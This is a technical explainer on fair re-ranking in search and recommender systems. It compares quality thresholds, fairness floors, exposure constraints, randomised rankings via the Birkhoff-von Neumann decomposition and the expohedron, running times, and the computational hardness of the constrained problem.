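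A weighted sum also requires both aims to be on comparable scales. In the master's thesis *Recommender Systems in Grocery Retail*, Orlowski (2026) used both methods to balance customers' likely purchases against products' value to the shop. For the weighted sum, Orlowski first rescaled both scores to between 0 and 1. A simple sort then gave the best list, whereas the ε-constraint version needed a solver. That version set a minimum for business value, and when the candidates could not meet it, as sometimes happened, the system fell back on the ordinary list.

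### Limits on each list or on the average

The choice between P, Q and R changes if the platform limits the average loss instead of the loss in each list. Suppose the same three options come up six times. With θ = 0.95 for each list, the program returns Q every time, and the unfairness score is 0.7. If only the average quality must reach 0.95, the platform can show P once and R five times. Quality then averages (1.00 + 5 × 0.94) / 6 = 0.95, and unfairness averages (0.8 + 5 × 0.4) / 6, or about 0.47.

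The drawback is that five of the six lists have a quality ratio of 0.94, below the level a per-list threshold would have guaranteed. The calculation also treats the occasions as independent. In a real series the balances carry over from one occasion to the next, so the unfairness scores would not simply average out. Randomised rankings mix orderings in a similar way, and researchers can compute exact frontiers for some of them.

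An average limit does little to protect individual searchers. If half the lists are unchanged, the other half can fall to 0.90 and still leave an average of 0.95. If 99 lists out of 100 are unchanged, the remaining one can have any ratio. The losses may also fall repeatedly on the same people. In the grocery study, Orlowski found that re-ranking and changing the model affected systematically different groups of customers, which an overall average would not show.

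Applying an average limit online requires a running account of the loss so far. To keep the average at θ or above, the next list must have a ratio of at least:

θ × (number of lists, including the next) − (sum of the ratios so far)

With an average limit of θ = 0.95, if nine lists are unchanged, the tenth can have a ratio as low as 0.50. A long run of easy queries would therefore let the program return one very poor list. A platform can prevent this by combining the two limits, for example by requiring an average of at least 0.95 and a minimum of 0.90 for every list. Both constraints are linear, so the problem remains an integer linear program.

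### How much reordering a threshold allows

In the three-candidate example, a quality ratio of 0.90 is a loose standard, because even the completely reversed order, C-B-A, scores 0.899. Any θ below 0.899 allows all six orders. When every position counts, the reversed order always has the lowest DCG, so its ratio is the lowest possible.

The lowest ratio that reordering can produce depends on how much the relevance scores differ. In Singh and Joachims's example, where six job applicants score between 0.75 and 0.80, reversing the list gives a ratio of 0.984, so a threshold of 0.98 would allow all 720 possible orders. The ratio falls furthest when only one candidate has any relevance and that candidate moves from first place to last. With n candidates, the ratio is then 1/log₂(n + 1), or 0.50 for three candidates, 0.29 for ten and 0.15 for 100.

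A threshold that excludes no rankings can still be reasonable, since reordering near-equal candidates does the searcher little harm. But a platform that sets θ to 0.90 may believe this restricts reordering when it doesn't.

List length also affects the ratio. Adding seven more candidates with C's relevance of 0.25 to the three-candidate list reduces the loss from swapping A and B from about 2.5 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. The swap lowers DCG by the same amount in both lists, but the longer list has a larger total DCG.

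Counting only the top k positions removes this dilution. However, the choice of k changes which orders pass:

| Order | Ratio counting first place only | Ratio counting the top two | Ratio counting all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A-C-B | 1 | 0.898 | 0.982 |
| B-A-C | 0.875 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| B-C-A | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.949 |
| C-A-B | 0.625 | 0.809 | 0.908 |
| C-B-A | 0.625 | 0.758 | 0.899 |

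A quality threshold can be interpreted only with its cut-off, the number of top positions that count toward quality. At θ = 0.94, a platform that counts all three positions can use four of the orders. If it counts the top two, it can use only A-B-C and B-A-C. If it counts only first place, it can use A-B-C and A-C-B, because a swap below first place doesn't change the measured quality.

This affected Biega and colleagues' experiments, where the cut-off changed along with the attention model. They note that the top-five constraint is easier to satisfy than the first-place one, which partly explains why their method did better when five positions shared the attention. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the attention model.

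When only first place counts, θ is the lowest gain that the candidate in first place may have, as a fraction of the best candidate's gain. If the scores fall steeply, even a loose threshold can prevent any change at the top. Suppose the two best candidates have relevance scores of 0.50 and 0.25. With the gain that Biega and colleagues use, 2 to the power of the score minus 1, the runner-up's ratio is 0.189/0.414, or about 0.46. A θ of 0.5 allows a loss of half the quality, but the best candidate would still have to come first in every ranking. Biega and colleagues saw the same effect in artificial data with exponentially falling scores, where the program with any θ of 0.5 or more did no better than ranking by relevance.

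One response is to set the limit relative to each list. For example, a platform could allow half of the largest possible loss. This would put θ at about 0.95 in the three-candidate example and about 0.992 for the six job applicants, where the higher value would restrict reordering even though it does the least harm there. Orlowski used a different relative bound, setting the floor on business value at a chosen percentile of the candidates' own scores. Relative bounds control more uniformly how much each list changes, but they do not guarantee a fixed limit on the searcher's loss.

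### Choosing a threshold

To choose θ, a platform can start by running the online program on the same series of past queries at several values and recording the unfairness score and the average and worst quality ratios for each. The results show where losing more ranking quality no longer reduces unfairness much. Because the frontier has steps and online scores fluctuate, the platform should check its choice on a later set of queries that it did not use for tuning.

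The grocery study makes such a comparison, though with a weight instead of a threshold and business value instead of fairness. Orlowski tested two models on a year of purchases by 1,500 customers, using simulated business values because the data did not include costs or stock levels. For one model, a mild setting raised business value by 6 to 8 per cent and lowered recall, the share of a customer's next purchases that the list contained, by 1 to 4 per cent. A stronger setting raised business value by 9 to 11 per cent and lowered recall by 2 to 6 per cent. An extreme setting raised business value by 14 to 29 per cent but lowered recall by 23 to 52 per cent. Orlowski treats the choice between these settings as a business decision, since the frontier does not show which is best.

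Replays rely on the system's own scores, so they cannot show how searchers would respond to the new lists. To measure that response, a platform needs an experiment that shows randomly chosen groups of searchers rankings made with different thresholds and compares their bookings, applications or purchases. The effects may be small, as with Thumbtack's single swaps, so the experiment may need a great many searches to detect them.

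Each group in such an experiment also needs its own record of attention and relevance. If the groups shared one record, corrections made under the looser threshold would reduce the imbalances left to correct under the stricter one. The stricter threshold would then look fairer than it would if the platform used it for everyone.

A platform or a regulator has to judge how much a searcher should give up for the sake of the people in the ranking, because neither replays nor experiments can determine this. The judgement may be easier to make about first place than about DCG. Candidates and searchers can understand the rule "Whoever appears first must be at least 80 per cent as relevant as the best match", which corresponds to θ = 0.80 with only first place counted and relevance as the gain. A platform could add a second constraint for the top ten results.

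### Distance to the frontier

A platform comparing several re-rankers or settings needs a way to judge fairness and quality together. In *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) propose DPFR (distance to the Pareto frontier of fairness and relevance), which measures how far each system is from the best achievable compromise. "Pareto frontier" is the general name for this kind of frontier.

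Their frontier differs from the one obtained by varying θ. They build it from the items that users actually chose or liked in the test data, not from a model's scores, so it shows what a recommender with perfect knowledge of users' tastes could achieve. Their fairness measures also reward equal exposure for all items, not exposure in proportion to relevance.

Rampisela and colleagues use an approximate procedure because checking every possible set of recommendations would take far too long. It starts by giving each user the most relevant recommendations. Then, one user at a time, it replaces the most frequently recommended item with one that few or no users have been shown. It records the relevance and fairness scores after each replacement, and stops when exposure is as even as the number of recommendation slots allows.

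The next step is to choose a reference point on the frontier. A parameter, α (alpha), sets how far along the frontier the point lies, from the most relevant end at 0 to the fairest end at 1. The default of 0.5 is the midpoint by length. A system's result is the straight-line distance from its own scores to that point:

distance = √[(relevance − reference relevance)² + (fairness − reference fairness)²]

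The measure gives the distance to a reference point, not to the nearest point on the frontier as its name suggests. A system on the frontier can still score badly if its balance differs from that of the reference point.

Rampisela and colleagues tested four recommenders on six datasets, each without re-ranking and with three re-rankers. The most relevant system was not the fairest on any dataset. The best system according to DPFR differed from the best according to a plain average of the fairness and relevance scores in 29 per cent of cases, ranging from none for beauty product reviews to 58 per cent for music listening records. On the datasets of shared videos and joke ratings, the frontier came close to the maximum for both aims on most measures, so recommendations there could, at least in principle, be made fair with very little loss of relevance.

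In a follow-up, *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested how far these results depend on the method. They first compared their approximate frontiers with exact ones. For each dataset, they took 100 small samples of two to five users and four or five items, and checked every possible set of recommendations. The approximate frontier matched the exact one in at least 93 of the 100 samples and differed only slightly in the rest. They could not run this test at realistic sizes, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items out of 100 for a single user.

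Rampisela and colleagues also created artificial systems with relevance scores spread evenly from zero to the maximum. DPFR and the plain average now disagreed about the best system in 74 per cent of cases. They conclude that averaging is unreliable because the score that varies more tends to dominate the average, but the disagreement alone does not show which method is right. They also found that DPFR correlated less strongly than the average with simple counts of relevant items and of different items shown, though this is only indirect evidence of a better balance.

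The result also depends on the distance measure. If DPFR adds the fairness and relevance gaps instead of using the straight-line distance, it ranks systems in the same order as the plain average. The straight-line distance also treats a 0.1 gap in fairness as equal to a 0.1 gap in relevance, so it sets a rate for trading one against the other, much like a weighted sum.

According to the 2026 study, fairness affects the distance even at α = 0, because the reference point there still has a fairness score. The original paper had said that only relevance counts at that value. Changing α makes little difference to the order of the systems where the frontier is short or their relevance scores are similar.

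As an alternative to α, Rampisela and colleagues suggest setting a minimum relevance, such as a normalised DCG of 0.8, and using the fairest point on the frontier that meets it. This is also the ε-constraint method, but their 0.8 means something different from θ = 0.8. Their minimum applies to relevance measured against what users chose, and no system they tested scored above 0.53 on that measure, whereas θ only compares the reordered list with the original.

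## What changes if fairness is the constraint or rankings are randomised?

A platform can instead fix how fair the list must be and choose the highest-quality list that complies. In round two of the three-candidate example, this means maximising DCG subject to a cap on the unfairness score. A cap of 0.60 gives B-A-C and a cap of 0.40 gives B-C-A, the same lists as quality thresholds of 0.97 and 0.94. Because quality is now the objective, the program never returns the equally fair but lower-quality C-B-A.

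With a cap of 0.30, no ranking qualifies, so the program has no solution. This cannot happen with a quality threshold. A platform that guarantees a minimum level of fairness therefore needs a rule for searches where no ranking meets that minimum, such as returning the fairest one available.

### Limits on group counts

Fairness floors are simplest for groups, since a platform can count how many members of each group appear near the top. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, set limits for every prefix of the list, meaning the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. For each prefix length k and each group g, the count must lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

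L(k, g) ≤ Σ X(i, j), summed over candidates i in g and positions j up to k ≤ U(k, g)

The variables X(i, j) are 0 or 1, as in the program with a quality threshold, and the objective is DCG or a similar measure. The limits don't depend on relevance or past rankings, so every list must satisfy them on its own.

Singh and Joachims give an example with six job applicants, three men with scores from 0.80 to 0.78 and three women with scores from 0.77 to 0.75. A fairness constraint could require that neither group fill more than half, rounded up, of the top k places for any k. Celis and colleagues prove that a greedy method finds the best list when each candidate belongs to one group and there are only upper limits. The method fills the list from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whom the limits allow. In this example, the best man comes first, a woman must come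 second, and the list alternates from there. DCG falls by only about 0.16 per cent. The women still get about 25 per cent less attention than the men, compared with 45 per cent less in the original order, because a man has the higher place in each pair.

The problem becomes much harder when one candidate can count towards several limits, for example on gender, ethnicity and age. If a candidate can count towards three or more, even deciding whether any list satisfies all the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Celis and colleagues offer a fast approximation for cases where plenty of candidates always fit the next place. It guarantees at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best achievable value, where Δ is the largest number of groups to which any candidate belongs, but its list may contain up to twice as many members of a group as the upper limits allow. The guarantee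 is weak, only one fifth for Δ = 3, although they expect much better results in practice.

They also warn against applying the method to people without further thought. They had web pages and documents in mind, where it matters little if two items of equal value have different chances of a high place because they belong to different groups. Job applicants might well object to such treatment.

### Limits on attention

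A floor can also apply to attention itself. Lopes, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations with minimum exposure guarantees*, use an integer linear program to maximise expected relevance while guaranteeing groups of items a minimum of exposure. Alves (2025), in *Making Recommendations Fairer*, a summary on the website of the recommendation company Recombee, describes two types of constraint. One gives each group at least a fixed proportion of all exposure. The other requires a protected group to have at least a set multiple of the exposure of an unprotected group. With w(j) as the attention that position j brings, a minimum share s for group g is:

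Σ w(j) × X(i, j), summed over candidates i in g and all positions j ≥ s × Σ w(j)

The program needs at most one 0-or-1 variable for each pair of an item and a recommendation slot. Choosing 10 recommendations from 1,000 items therefore takes at most 10,000 variables, while a model that ranks all 1,000 would need a million.

In tests on past data, Lopes and colleagues increased the exposure of disadvantaged groups at "a small cost of recommendation accuracy". Alves calls the drop modest and says a parameter controls its size. More active users often kept the same accuracy, probably because they already chose less popular items. Their stable accuracy suggests less active users lost more accuracy.

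An exposure floor for a group may do little for most of its members. In the original order of the job applicants, the women get about 36 per cent of the attention, using DCG's discount as the attention weight. Suppose the platform requires them to get at least half. Only lists with a woman in first place can reach that share, and the best of them moves the highest-scoring woman from fourth place to first and leaves the other two in fifth and sixth. DCG falls by about 0.6 per cent.

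Platforms also set exposure limits for commercial reasons. *Multi-channel Integrated Recommendation with Exposure Constraints* (2023) describes a service that mixes items from several channels and maximises clicks and payments over a period. A lower limit helps new channels grow, and an upper limit prevents any one channel from crowding out the rest. The limits apply to the whole period, so individual lists can vary, much as they do under amortised fairness.

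### Who bears the uncertainty

A platform sets its limits before it knows the scores in future searches. A fairness floor guarantees candidates a minimum level of fairness, however much ranking quality searchers lose as a result. A loss budget instead caps that loss, and candidates get whatever fairness the budget allows.

Singh and Joachims also consider a version of their example in which the men score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women just 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The same two rules then have very different effects:

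| Women's scores | Loss of DCG if women must get half the attention | Largest share for women if DCG may fall by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77, 0.76, 0.75 | 0.6% | More than half |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 25% | 39% |

The choice between a fairness floor and a limit on lost quality hardly matters when the scores are close. When they are far apart, the floor reduces measured quality for searchers by a quarter, while the limit leaves the women only slightly above their original 36 per cent.

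Some theoretical results suggest that a floor on each producer's exposure need not reduce ranking quality. *Equity by Design* (2026) gives the example of 1,000 listeners who each receive one song and 10 artists who must each reach at least 100 listeners. Every listener can still get their favourite, but only if each artist is the favourite of exactly 100 listeners. The paper notes that such results assume one recommendation per consumer and far more consumers than producers, and that real platforms meet neither condition.

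Some searchers may also lose more ranking quality than others. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) shows that fairness constraints for items can worsen results for users whose preferences the platform does not know, such as new users. In the worst case, the algorithm recommends them the items that people in general like least, even when it is designed to do the best it can for the worst-off user. This is probably because the platform has no data on how much these users would dislike such a list. In a test on a recommender for scientific preprints, the trade-off was also steeper for groups of users with similar tastes.

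### Fairness to users and providers together

One response is to protect users as well as providers. The FairRec method (Patro et al., 2020) guarantees providers a minimum exposure and tries to distribute the resulting loss fairly among users.

*CPFair* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo, 2022) instead puts both user and provider fairness into the objective. Its program selects K of each user's N most relevant items. A variable A(u, i) is 1 if user u's new list includes the item at position i in the old one, and each user's variables must add up to K. The provider gap is the average exposure of popular items minus that of less popular ones. The user gap compares recommendation quality for frequent and less frequent users. The program combines relevance with both gaps, and a greedy algorithm solves it.

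Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo (2024), in *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization*, extend the method as CP-FairRank and add a comparison between users with mainstream and less mainstream tastes. Across eight datasets and four recommendation models, average accuracy was 0.2832 without re-ranking, 0.2756 when the program optimised only for fairness to providers, and 0.2868 when it optimised for fairness to both providers and users. No reordering can beat the original list by the model's own scores, so the rise means the new lists matched users' recorded choices slightly better.

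CP-FairRank counts an item as exposed wherever it appears in the list, so it does not address position bias. It also aims for equal exposure rather than exposure in proportion to relevance. Rahmani and colleagues chose not to make fairness a hard constraint because that could reduce accuracy. They used a weighted sum instead, which guarantees neither a minimum exposure for providers nor a maximum loss for users.

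### Randomised rankings

Each of these programs returns one list. Singh and Joachims instead calculate a probability distribution over orderings, and the platform draws a list from it for each search. The variables therefore don't have to be whole numbers.

Their variable P(i, j) is the probability that candidate i appears in position j. It can take any value from 0 to 1. The probabilities for each candidate add up to 1, as do the probabilities for each position. The program is:

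maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ gain(i) × P(i, j) / log(j + 1)

subject to a fairness condition on expected attention, Σⱼ w(j) × P(i, j)

The objective and the condition are both linear in P, and no variable has to be a whole number, so the problem is an ordinary linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently.

Consider two candidates, S and T, with relevance scores of 0.55 and 0.45. First place brings 0.7 of the attention and second place 0.3. Equity of attention requires S to get 0.55 on average. If S comes first with probability p, then:

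0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.55, so p = 0.625

The matrix of place probabilities is:

| Candidate | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| T | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The platform shows S-T in 62.5 per cent of searches and T-S in the rest. Showing T-S lowers DCG by about 4.4 per cent, so the average loss is about 1.7 per cent.

If the scores were 0.80 and 0.20, S would deserve 0.80 of the attention but could get at most 0.70, so the program would have no solution. Singh and Joachims note that the same can happen with groups whose average relevance differs too much. Adding candidates from outside the two groups, or from the more relevant one, can make a fair solution possible.

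"Fairness of Exposure in Rankings" shows how to write three group standards as linear constraints. The first gives both groups the same average exposure. The second makes each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance, and the third makes each group's expected clicks proportional to its average relevance. In the paper's example of ranking job applicants, the original order gives the men 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women.

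Under the equal-exposure constraint, DCG falls from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or about 0.4 per cent. One way to achieve this is to alternate men and women down the list, putting a man first half of the time and a woman first the other half. The best single list that gives women at least half of the attention loses 0.6 per cent, so randomising loses slightly less DCG here and also splits the attention exactly in half. Even with randomising, equal exposure can lower DCG much more when the scores are far apart. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same random mixture would lower DCG by about 21 per cent.

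### From probabilities to orderings

With more than two candidates, the probabilities do not directly give a list to show. The Birkhoff-von Neumann decomposition solves this by expressing the table of probabilities as a weighted average of complete orderings. By a theorem, this is possible for any square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1.

For candidates A, B and C, with relevance scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the linear program for exact equity gives these probabilities:

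| Candidate | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The decomposition starts with an ordering whose three entries are all above zero, such as B-C-A, with entries of 0.40, 0.75 and 0.40. The algorithm uses the smallest entry, 0.40, as the probability of B-C-A and subtracts it from all three. It then does the same for A-C-B, whose smallest remaining entry is 0.35, which leaves A-B-C with 0.25. The platform therefore shows B-C-A 40 per cent of the time, A-C-B 35 per cent and A-B-C 25 per cent.

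The random mixture loses about 2.7 per cent of DCG on average. The fixed series of four lists shown earlier also gave everyone exactly the right share, with a loss of 2.8 per cent. The mixture does slightly better because its proportions aren't limited to quarters, but it more often shows B-C-A, the worst list for searchers in either set.

For n candidates, a decomposition needs at most (n − 1)² + 1 orderings, which is 5 for three candidates and 9,802 for 100.

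### Fair in expectation

The program guarantees fairness only in expectation (on average over many draws), so any single list can be unfair. S and T deserve 0.55 and 0.45 of the attention, but in every list a searcher sees, the candidate ranked first gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3.

Short runs of searches can also miss the target. Over eight searches, S should come first five times, but the chance of exactly five is only about 28 per cent, and the chance that T never comes first is about 2 per cent. The 2.7 per cent loss of quality is also an average, and a searcher who draws B-C-A loses 5.1 per cent.

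Singh and Joachims recommend using a code based on the user's identity to choose the list, so that a person who repeats a search sees the same order. This is less confusing for the user, but attention can then even out only across different users.

A platform can avoid most of the luck by scheduling the lists instead of drawing them at random. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) uses a sequence that keeps each ordering as close as possible to its intended proportion throughout. For S and T, it would show S-T in about five of every eight searches and T-S in the other three, which would be spread out. In the paper's experiments, attention approached its targets faster with this schedule than with random draws.

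### The expohedron

Singh and Joachims's linear program finds the one point on the fairness-quality frontier where fairness is perfect. Kletti and colleagues find the whole frontier by working directly with attention instead of place probabilities.

Each ordering can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the amounts of attention that the candidates get. A-B-C, for example, is the point (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The six possible orderings are the corners of a hexagon, and the points on or inside it are exactly the divisions of attention that the platform can achieve by mixing orderings. Kletti and colleagues call this shape the expohedron. For two candidates it is a line segment, and for n candidates it has n − 1 dimensions, because the total attention is fixed. The matrix of place probabilities has n² entries, so the expohedron is a much smaller space to search.

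Unfairness is the straight-line distance from a point to the target division of attention. Quality is the sum of each candidate's relevance multiplied by their attention. The algorithm follows the frontier in four steps:

1. Start at the target, where unfairness is zero.
2. Move in the direction that raises quality fastest, giving more attention to candidates of above-average relevance and less to the others.
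3. On reaching a face of the expohedron, continue along that face in the direction that now raises quality fastest.
4. Repeat on smaller and smaller faces until reaching the corner where candidates are in order of relevance.

In the three-candidate example, the path has two straight parts:

| Point on the frontier | Attention to A | Attention to B | Attention to C | Distance from target | Share of maximum quality |
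|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.932 |
| Turning point | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.194 | 0.989 |
| Order of relevance | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.255 | 1 |

At the turning point, C is always ranked last and has lost more than half of its fair share, while B gets more than its fair share. From there, the path runs along the edge of the hexagon where C stays last, and attention moves from B to A. A platform that accepts a compromise near the turning point would put almost all the unfairness on the least relevant candidate.

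Perfect fairness reduces quality by 6.8 per cent in this table, compared with 2.7 per cent in the linear program. Both divide attention in the same way, but the expohedron method uses the steeper attention weights as the discount in its quality measure.

The path has at most n − 1 straight parts. Finding each takes about as long as sorting the candidates, so finding the whole frontier takes O(n² log n) time, which grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. A second algorithm turns any chosen point into a mixture of orderings. It picks a corner, draws a line from it through the point to the far side of the shape, and repeats this on the face where the line ends. This also takes O(n² log n) time and yields at most n orderings, so 100 candidates need at most 100 lists instead of 9,802.

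### Reported running times

Kletti and colleagues ran the methods on a laptop, using 198 queries from the TREC 2020 fair-ranking data and 795 from the MSLR web search data, all with fewer than 100 items. The average times per query, in seconds, were:

| Step | Method | TREC | MSLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fairest point only | Linear program | 0.086 | 2.137 |
| Find the frontier | Quadratic program | 0.842 | 15.210 |
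| Find the frontier | Expohedron | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| Convert to orderings | Birkhoff-von Neumann | 2.262 | 29.171 |
| Convert to orderings | Expohedron | 0.074 | 0.540 |

The quadratic program gave the same frontier as the expohedron method, as theory predicts. The expohedron method took 0.16 seconds on TREC and 0.56 seconds on MSLR, including the time to deliver 1,000 rankings. The linear program and its decomposition took 2.39 and 31.35 seconds. Most of the time saved was in converting solutions to orderings. On TREC, solving the linear program alone took hardly longer than tracing the whole frontier with the expohedron method.

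A much simpler method uses a controller that, for each search, adds a bonus to the scores of items that have fallen behind their targets and sorts the list again. Its results were almost indistinguishable from the frontier, and it reached the targets fastest, though it has not been proven optimal. It took less than 0.03 seconds for 1,000 rankings. Kletti and colleagues conclude that the expohedron becomes quicker over several thousand rankings because it does its main calculation only once. At 10,000 rankings, this was true on TREC, but on MSLR the controller was still more than twice as fast.

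The expohedron method assumes that the same query, with the same candidates and scores, recurs many times. It treats each query separately, so a candidate who gets too little attention in one search cannot make it up in a different one, whereas Biega and colleagues' running totals allow this. It also assumes that attention depends only on position. If searchers stop once they have found a good result, the attention for second place depends on who is first, and the geometry no longer applies. Finally, the target must be achievable and must give a more relevant item at least as much attention as a less relevant one. When exact proportionality is impossible, Kletti and colleagues move the target towards equal attention by the smallest amount that makes it achievable.

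Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* that the running time of the exact method grows too quickly for practical use when it is extended to groups, because the number of faces on the path is not known in advance. They instead approximate the frontier with curves on a sphere that passes through all the corners of the expohedron. Their fastest version took 0.28 seconds per query on TREC and 0.56 on MSLR, compared with 1.23 and 4.45 for a quadratic program that found 20 points. More accurate versions took longer.

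### Which formulation suits whom

A loss budget is safer for an operator whose searchers can easily go elsewhere, because it caps the loss on every search and the program always has a solution. A floor makes more sense if the operator has promised sellers or artists minimum exposure, or if the law requires it. An operator can impose both in the same program, but must decide in advance which to relax when no list meets both. Randomised or scheduled rankings suit popular queries whose candidates change slowly.

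A regulator gains little from a loss budget, because a platform can comply without reordering anything. Limits on group counts are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector who knows each candidate's group can check them on a single page of results. Checking an exposure floor over a period requires the platform's logs and an agreed model of attention. Randomised rankings are harder still to check from outside. An inspector would need about 360 independent draws to estimate how often S comes first to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. If the platform always shows the same user the same order, each draw requires a separate account.

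How often the search will be repeated matters most to a person in the ranking. A seller who appears in the same popular search every day can expect a schedule or a running total to bring them close to the intended share of attention. An applicant for a single vacancy may appear in only one list, so a random draw gives them a chance of a high place but nothing to make up for a low one. A floor that applies to every list protects the applicant's group immediately, but it may do so by promoting another member of the group.

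## Can the program be solved fast enough?

A platform must solve the integer program again for every query, because each ranking changes the balances. With n candidates there are n² variables, so the 3,944 Boston Airbnb listings in one of Biega and colleagues' tests would need about 15.6 million. *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi, 2022) allows only 50 milliseconds to compute a ranking, so that users notice no delay. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (Lu, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) uses a limit of 100 milliseconds at a large online marketplace.

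The program can often be much smaller than n² suggests. In Biega and colleagues' tests, only the top five places count, so the program needs variables only for those places, which comes to 19,720 variables for Boston. The remaining items can stay in order of relevance. Long lists in which every place counts are harder to solve.

### Why one constraint makes the problem harder

Without the quality constraint, the program is an assignment problem, in which each candidate gets one place and the total penalty is as low as possible. Sorting is enough to solve it for fair re-ranking. For arbitrary penalties, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment in time that grows with the cube of the list's length, or roughly a million steps for 100 candidates.

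Requiring whole numbers adds no difficulty here. If the variables can take any value from 0 to 1 (the linear relaxation), the possible solutions form a many-sided shape whose corners are exactly the complete orderings, as *Finite-Sample Inference for Sparsely Permuted Linear Regression* (2026) explains. A linear objective always reaches its minimum at a corner, so an ordinary linear program can return a complete ordering. *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* (2007) uses this property to optimise rankings.

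The quality constraint cuts off part of the shape and creates a new corner wherever the cut crosses an edge between two orderings. Each new corner is a mixture of those two orderings, so the relaxation's best solution is either a single ordering or a mixture of two.

Round two of the three-candidate example shows the effect at θ = 0.96. B-A-C has an unfairness score of 0.60 and a quality ratio of 0.975, and B-C-A has a score of 0.40 and a ratio of 0.949. The relaxation puts a weight of about 42 per cent on B-A-C and 58 per cent on B-C-A, which gives an average ratio of exactly 0.96 and an average score of about 0.48. A platform could draw one of the two lists at random with those probabilities, but more than half of its searchers would then get a list below the threshold. If every list must meet the threshold, the lowest possible unfairness score is 0.60.

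### How hard is the problem in theory?

Berger, Bonifaci and colleagues (2009), in *Budgeted matching and budgeted matroid intersection via the gasoline puzzle*, studied a more general version of the problem, in which each pairing of a candidate with a place can have any value and any cost. They note that finding the most valuable set of pairings within a single budget is NP-hard because it includes, as a special case, the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit.

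They also give a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the best value. It is too slow to be practical, since guaranteeing a result within 10 per cent of the best for 100 candidates and 100 places could take on the order of 10⁸⁰ steps. *An EPTAS for Budgeted Matching and Budgeted Matroid Intersection via Representative Sets* (Doron-Arad, Kulik and Shachnai, 2023) gives a more efficient scheme, whose running time still grows as a power of the list's length, but that power no longer rises with the accuracy required. Neither result applies directly to re-ranking, because budgeted matching lets a solution leave candidates out. Berger and colleagues' method relies on being able to do this, and they leave the version that fills every place as an open problem.

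Re-ranking also has more structure than the general problem, because a candidate's contribution to quality is always their gain multiplied by the place's discount. A proof that the general problem is hard for arbitrary values therefore does not show that re-ranking is hard.

That structure alone does not make the problem easy. Suppose half the candidates are owed more attention than any place in the list brings and all have the same relevance score, while the other half are owed none and all share a higher score. The fairest list then gives the first half the most total attention. Each place given to someone in that half adds a known amount of attention and subtracts a known amount of DCG. Choosing those places is a knapsack problem in which the number of items chosen is fixed, and it is NP-hard if the attention weights and discounts can be any decreasing numbers.

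DCG's discounts are a fixed sequence, so this argument does not cover them. The closest published proof is in *Single machine scheduling with two competing agents and equal job processing times*, where Oron, Shabtay and Steiner consider two parties whose jobs share one machine. They prove that some versions of this problem are NP-hard even when all jobs take equally long. In that case, a job's weighted completion time is its weight multiplied by its place in the queue, much like gain multiplied by discount. But the place number rises in equal steps, whereas DCG uses a logarithm, and the scheduling objective has no absolute values. Whether re-ranking with the standard DCG discount is NP-hard therefore appears to be an open question.

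If only a fixed number of top places count, the problem is not NP-hard in the usual sense, because checking every way to fill them takes polynomial time. This is little help in practice, since there are about 9 billion ways to fill five places from 100 candidates. However, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a solver may handle typical lists well. A platform needs to know how long the solver takes on its own lists and how much fairness a faster method would lose.

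### Putting a price on lost quality

The Lagrangian method replaces the quality constraint with a price, λ, on lost quality:

minimise unfairness score + λ × (θ − quality ratio)

For any given penalty on lost quality, this is an assignment problem again, with a new value for each placement. A low penalty produces fairer lists that may fail the threshold, and a high one produces lists that pass it easily. The method searches for the lowest penalty at which the list passes. In effect, it uses a weighted sum and adjusts the weight to meet the threshold.

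At θ = 0.96 in round two, a weight of 5 on quality gives B-C-A, which falls below the quality limit, and a weight of 10 gives A-B-C, which has more quality than necessary. Repeatedly halving the interval between a weight that is too low and one that is high enough leads to about 7.6, where B-C-A and B-A-C tie. The method returns B-A-C because it meets the limit.

The search also shows how much better any other list could be. With the final penalty weight, the minimum of the penalized objective is about 0.48, so no list that meets the threshold can have a lower unfairness score. The linear relaxation has the same minimum, and *Approximation Algorithms for the Multiply Constrained Assignment Problem* states that the two are equal for assignment problems with several side constraints. *A branch-and-bound algorithm for the singly constrained assignment problem* (2007) uses such bounds to find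 exact solutions, discarding any group of orderings whose bound is worse than the value of the best list found so far.

The Lagrangian method alone can miss the best list, as a weighted sum can. In the earlier choice between P, Q and R at θ = 0.95, it returns P, although Q also meets the quality limit and is fairer.

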